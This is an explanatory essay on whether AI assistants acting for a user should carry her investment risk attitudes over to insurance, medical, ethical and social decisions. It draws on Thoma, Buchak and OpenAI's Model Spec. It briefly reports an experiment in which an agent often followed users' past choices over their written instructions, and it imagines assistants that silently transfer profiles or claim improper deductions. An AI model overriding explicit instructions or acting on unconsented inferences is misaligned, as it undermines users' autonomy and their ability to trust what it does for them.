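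Which argument is stronger depends partly on what a risk attitude is. In Thoma's example, one treatment costs a patient 2 years of life for certain, and another has a 10% chance of costing her 18 years, or 1.8 on average. A cautious patient would choose the certain loss, but her agent picks the gamble, and she happens to lose no years. If attitudes to chance are desires, as Bradley and Stefánsson hold, the agent denied her something she wanted. If they are ways of structuring one's aims, as Buchak holds, the agent used a different reasonable means to the same end.

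Thoma concludes that, on Bradley and Stefánsson's view, the usual reasons for respecting a person's desires extend to her risk attitudes. On Buchak's view, deference has to rest on respect for her autonomy, and it is less clear that this is enough. A shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces also has a settled way of pursuing his aims, but nobody wrongs him by handing him the one on the right. A risk attitude could matter more than this habit, perhaps because it is part of someone's character. Even so, Thoma points out that a cautious person might be happy for somebody acting on her behalf to take more risks.

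A proxy agent is meant to act as Dana would in each domain, so it can use her investment profile elsewhere only as evidence of what she would do there. If the evidence is weak, the agent will misrepresent her. An off-the-shelf tool doesn't need that evidence, because experts decide which deductibles are sensible and Dana picks one. In one arrangement that Clatterbuck and colleagues list, developers set a different risk attitude for each domain, so an agent handling money is more cautious than one booking restaurants, whoever the user is. But a developer could still transfer Dana's profile without telling her, for example by preselecting "aggressive" in her insurance tool because she once chose it for her portfolio.

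Dana may need both kinds of agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients, while doctors and travel agents do not. An assistant that writes to her employer in her name represents her, so the case for deferring to her is strong. For her choice of deductible, a short menu with the likely costs of each option might serve her better than trying to imitate her.

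### Four conditions for legitimate transfer

An assistant that applies Dana's investment profile to another domain should be able to answer her if she objects. Four conditions could help justify the transfer.

| Condition | A case where it holds | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| She consented to this use | Dana sees that her investment answers point to a $2,500 deductible and tells the assistant to go by them | She answered the questions for her broker, and the assistant found them in her email |
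| She endorses the trait | She knows the odds and thinks it wasteful to insure against losses she can afford | She holds volatile shares because she believes they always recover within a year |
| She can review or reverse the choice | The assistant shows her the deductible a week before enrolment closes | The assistant sends her employer a blunt letter |
| The risk falls on her | She lives alone and would pay any bill from her savings | Her policy also covers her husband and children |

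Companies can easily obtain consent that means little. A user who ticks a box allowing "personalisation" has not agreed to let her investment choices influence advice about her surgery. To agree to that, she would need to know roughly what would change and how good the evidence is. An honest request might read: "You invest boldly, so I'd suggest the higher deductible, although people's investments hardly predict which insurance they want." Most users would probably ask for a better reason. Dana could also accept the inference for her deductible but refuse it for her treatment.

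Requiring endorsement keeps an assistant from copying a user's habits and mistakes, but a person can endorse a trait in only one domain. Dana may be proud of her nerve as an investor and think the same nerve would be foolish in a patient. The developer therefore has to find out whether she wants the assistant to act on the trait in the new domain, not just whether she likes having it. Her attitudes can also conflict within a single domain. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about both each short-term investment and how much money he will have at retirement. Safe investments satisfy the first attitude but may conflict with the second, so his adviser has to learn which one he would stand by.

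Being able to reverse a choice protects Dana only if she can do so before the harm occurs. Lowering her deductible after she has broken a leg won't reduce what she owes for it. Her approval afterwards is also poor evidence that the assistant was right to take the risk, since a client might well be pleased with an adviser's gamble just because it paid off. And reversibility makes an unauthorised choice less harmful but doesn't authorise it, just as a neighbour who borrows a car and returns it undamaged should still have asked.

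The last condition is more plausible if it gives a user's risk attitude less weight the more of the possible loss falls on people who haven't accepted it. Requiring that a choice affect nobody else would rule out almost every choice. Dana's husband has a risk attitude of his own, and her children depend on her to be careful on their behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly argue that drivers can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, but a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit, even if it could do so accurately.

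These conditions can't always substitute for one another. If Dana has refused the transfer, the assistant can't justify it by letting her reverse the result. But her consent can be less specific when little is at stake. If an assistant books slightly tighter flight connections because she is bold with money, a general permission and a setting she can change may be enough. For an operation, the assistant needs her decision about that operation, which makes authorisation from the profile unnecessary.

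### Ethical risks and social risks

The ethical items in DOSPERT include acts that wrong other people, such as presenting somebody else's work as one's own. A person with a high score might not be much afraid of getting caught, or might see little wrong with the act. Either way, she has no right to do it, so she can't give an assistant that right. Even if she consents to having her risk profile applied to the new choice, endorses the trait and reviews every draft, the assistant should still refuse to plagiarise for her.

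The objection is to acting on such a willingness, so it doesn't rule out every use of the answers. Ethics and health scores were closely related in one of the original DOSPERT samples, so Dana's answers about cheating might help predict how she looks after her health. That use would not wrong a third party, though Dana might reasonably resent it.

Applying a user's attitude toward investment risk to ethical choices is more dangerous. An assistant preparing a bold investor's tax return might claim deductions she isn't entitled to, assuming she would accept the chance of an audit. She would bear that risk, but she would be keeping money that belongs to the public. If the law is unclear and she reports the facts truthfully, she may reasonably decide whether a deduction is worth a possible dispute, and her risk attitude is relevant to that decision. The assistant therefore has to distinguish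 uncertainty about the rules from willingness to break them before it considers her risk profile.

A developer can't leave decisions about risk entirely to the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI agent often acts together with its user and the people who design and supervise it, and that the people involved then share responsibility for the result. If an agent filed fraudulent tax returns because its user had scored high on ethical risk-taking, that score would hardly excuse the developer.

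Social risks are harder to judge because they fall partly on other people. If Dana asks for a raise and her manager refuses, she bears most of the consequences. If her complaint names a colleague as a witness, her employer may also retaliate against him, a risk he has not agreed to take. A blunt letter could also sour relations in a team whose other members had no say in it. Dana's own willingness to take risks is therefore not enough to decide how much risk to her colleagues is acceptable.

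The letter also carries Dana's name, so her manager will read its tone as hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an assistant that sends insults completely out of character for its user, who can justifiably deny responsibility. But the recipient has read the insults, and an explanation may not repair the relationship. An accurate imitation can also go wrong, because Dana may usually be blunt with her managers but have resolved to handle this one differently. The assistant can offer her a mild draft and a firm one, and let her decide which risk to take.

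### When nobody knows the user's attitude

Some decisions can't wait for the user's answer, and a new user may have no risk profile. Buchak discusses a principle for such cases in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. As Thoma reports it, someone choosing for another person should defer to her risk attitude if he knows it, and otherwise use the most risk-averse attitude within reasonable limits. Buchak uses this principle to argue that the interests of the worse off matter more than those of the better off. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing which of its members they will be.

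Take Thoma's two treatments, and suppose that the most cautious reasonable person has the risk function r(p) = p². She has a 90% chance of avoiding the loss of 18 years, so the gamble is worth

−18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42

years to her, which is worse than a certain loss of 2. An agent following Buchak's principle would therefore choose the certain loss for a patient it knew nothing about.

Buchak defends this caution by claiming that a reasonable person could fault an agent for being too bold on her behalf but not, within those limits, for being too careful. Thoma objects that Buchak's original article doesn't explain this asymmetry. The patient who would have gambled seems to have a complaint too, since the agent's caution made her lose two years for certain.

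Buchak later compared making a risky choice for one person to dividing goods among that person's possible future selves, where the self who does worst deserves special concern. Thoma replies that this comparison would also justify caution when the agent knows the person is willing to take risks, a case in which Buchak's principle requires deferring to the person. In a talk abstract, Buchak (2026) develops the comparison into a single framework for both cases.

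Other philosophers disagree about when caution is appropriate. Thoma describes an argument by Hecht that an agent may gamble for someone if the gamble could lift her above the threshold of a minimally decent life. If the mild treatment would leave Dana in constant pain, choosing it because it is predictable would be a poor way to protect her. But Jonker holds that people's vulnerability is a reason to be especially careful with them. Which position fits a case may depend on whether the safe option is bearable.

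Bovens thinks an agent may reasonably be more cautious than the person she is choosing for, because the agent will feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma answers that if the agent's own attitude may count, it is unclear why only cautious attitudes should. Bovens's argument is also weaker for software. A developer may have reason to be cautious because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity, but that doesn't make caution better for Dana.

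Several critics object to how Buchak uses the principle. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that her method can recommend choices that everyone affected would reject. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) finds the assumptions behind the veil untenable, and Mogensen objects to requiring caution on behalf of future generations. These criticisms apply less directly to an assistant choosing for one living user.

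The main difficulty for Dana's assistant is deciding what counts as knowing her attitude to risk. If risk attitudes in investing and in the new domain have a correlation of only 0.1, her investments leave her attitude in the new domain almost completely unknown, so Buchak's principle would favour a cautious choice over a slightly bold one. Under Thoma's deferential view, an agent may act on its best guess only after taking reasonable steps to find out the person's attitude. If Dana is available, asking her is an obvious step, so consulting only her portfolio would not be enough.

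### Are cautious defaults paternalistic or costly?

Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an account of paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy, without her consent, because one believes it will benefit her. A cautious default that Dana can see and change interferes very little with her autonomy. The default becomes paternalistic if the assistant hides the bold treatment from her, or keeps steering her away from it after she has said she understands the odds and wants it.

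Cost is a more serious objection when an assistant makes many small choices. Suppose that over five years it makes 200 bookings for Dana and can add cancellation cover to each for $12. Without cover, each booking has a 4% chance of costing her $200, or $8 on average. Always buying cover costs her $2,400, while never buying it costs $1,600 on average, with only about a 6% chance of costing more than $2,400 if the cancellations are independent. A default of buying cover looks prudent for any one booking, but over all 200 it costs her an average of $800 more than going without.

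Dana might well want cover on a single booking but reject it for all 200. In a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Thoma argued that people's attitudes to small and large gambles tend to be inconsistent in this way. The inconsistency is irrational under expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't settle which attitude should change. A developer who wants the agent to follow human attitudes to risk must therefore decide which attitude it should follow.

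Whether a user's risk profile has authority over a new choice depends partly on whom the agent acts for. Artificial agents decide for people, but it is often unclear which people, a difficulty Thoma calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. A designer thinking about one car has to take the behaviour of all the others as given, while a designer thinking about every car at once can look for the driving styles that are collectively safest.

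Adding up the outcomes of many choices is easier to justify within one person's life than across different people. Dana gets the savings from her uneventful bookings and pays for the cancelled ones, so it makes sense to judge all 200 bookings together. A developer's agent might instead advise a million patients about Thoma's two treatments. If they all take the certain loss, they lose 2 million years of life between them. If they all gamble, they lose about 1.8 million, but those losses fall on about 100,000 people, who lose 18 years each. The patients who lose nothing can't give any of their years to the others. A developer who chose the gamble for everyone because it loses fewer years in total would need a better justification than the one for skipping Dana's cancellation cover.

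### Developers' rules on autonomy and inference

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes predicting a user's decision from making it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret and help her reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of what she "might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, Dana's assistant could mention that she usually regrets blunt letters, but could not quietly soften this one because it predicted that she would eventually agree with the change.

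The same version has a section on memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should

- not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so;
- distinguish what the user said from what they inferred;
- never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank;
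- disclose an assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly.

These rules would block most careless transfers. "Put this year's bonus into something risky" is a request about one bonus, and a model that stored it as "likes risk" would break the first rule. According to the same section, information suitable for a private answer may be out of place in a message to others. In its example, a model must not reveal a user's pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues.

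In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow instructions, even where some people might disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It also aims to keep its models from causing serious harm to users themselves. These aims can conflict when the user is the only person at risk. On Mowshowitz's reading of the new Spec, the model should warn a user who is making a foolish choice and then let her make it. This guidance fits a choice Dana has announced, such as taking the bold treatment. It is less helpful for a choice she has left to the assistant, because she has not yet made a decision for it to respect.

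For such gaps, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement that stays faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the Spec's value of care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected, which would cover the colleague named in Dana's complaint. But "good judgement" could mean a cautious default, an average one or a guess based on Dana's investments. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases.

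Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule against treating inferences as instructions is easy to test, but it covers only situations that someone foresaw. A model that relies on good character might recognise that a risk profile shouldn't be transferred to a new choice even when no rule says so, but users would find it harder to predict how it will use their profiles.

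Published rules describe how models should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the agent running on GPT-5.4 often followed users' past choices rather than their written instructions. OpenAI released that model before this version of the Spec.
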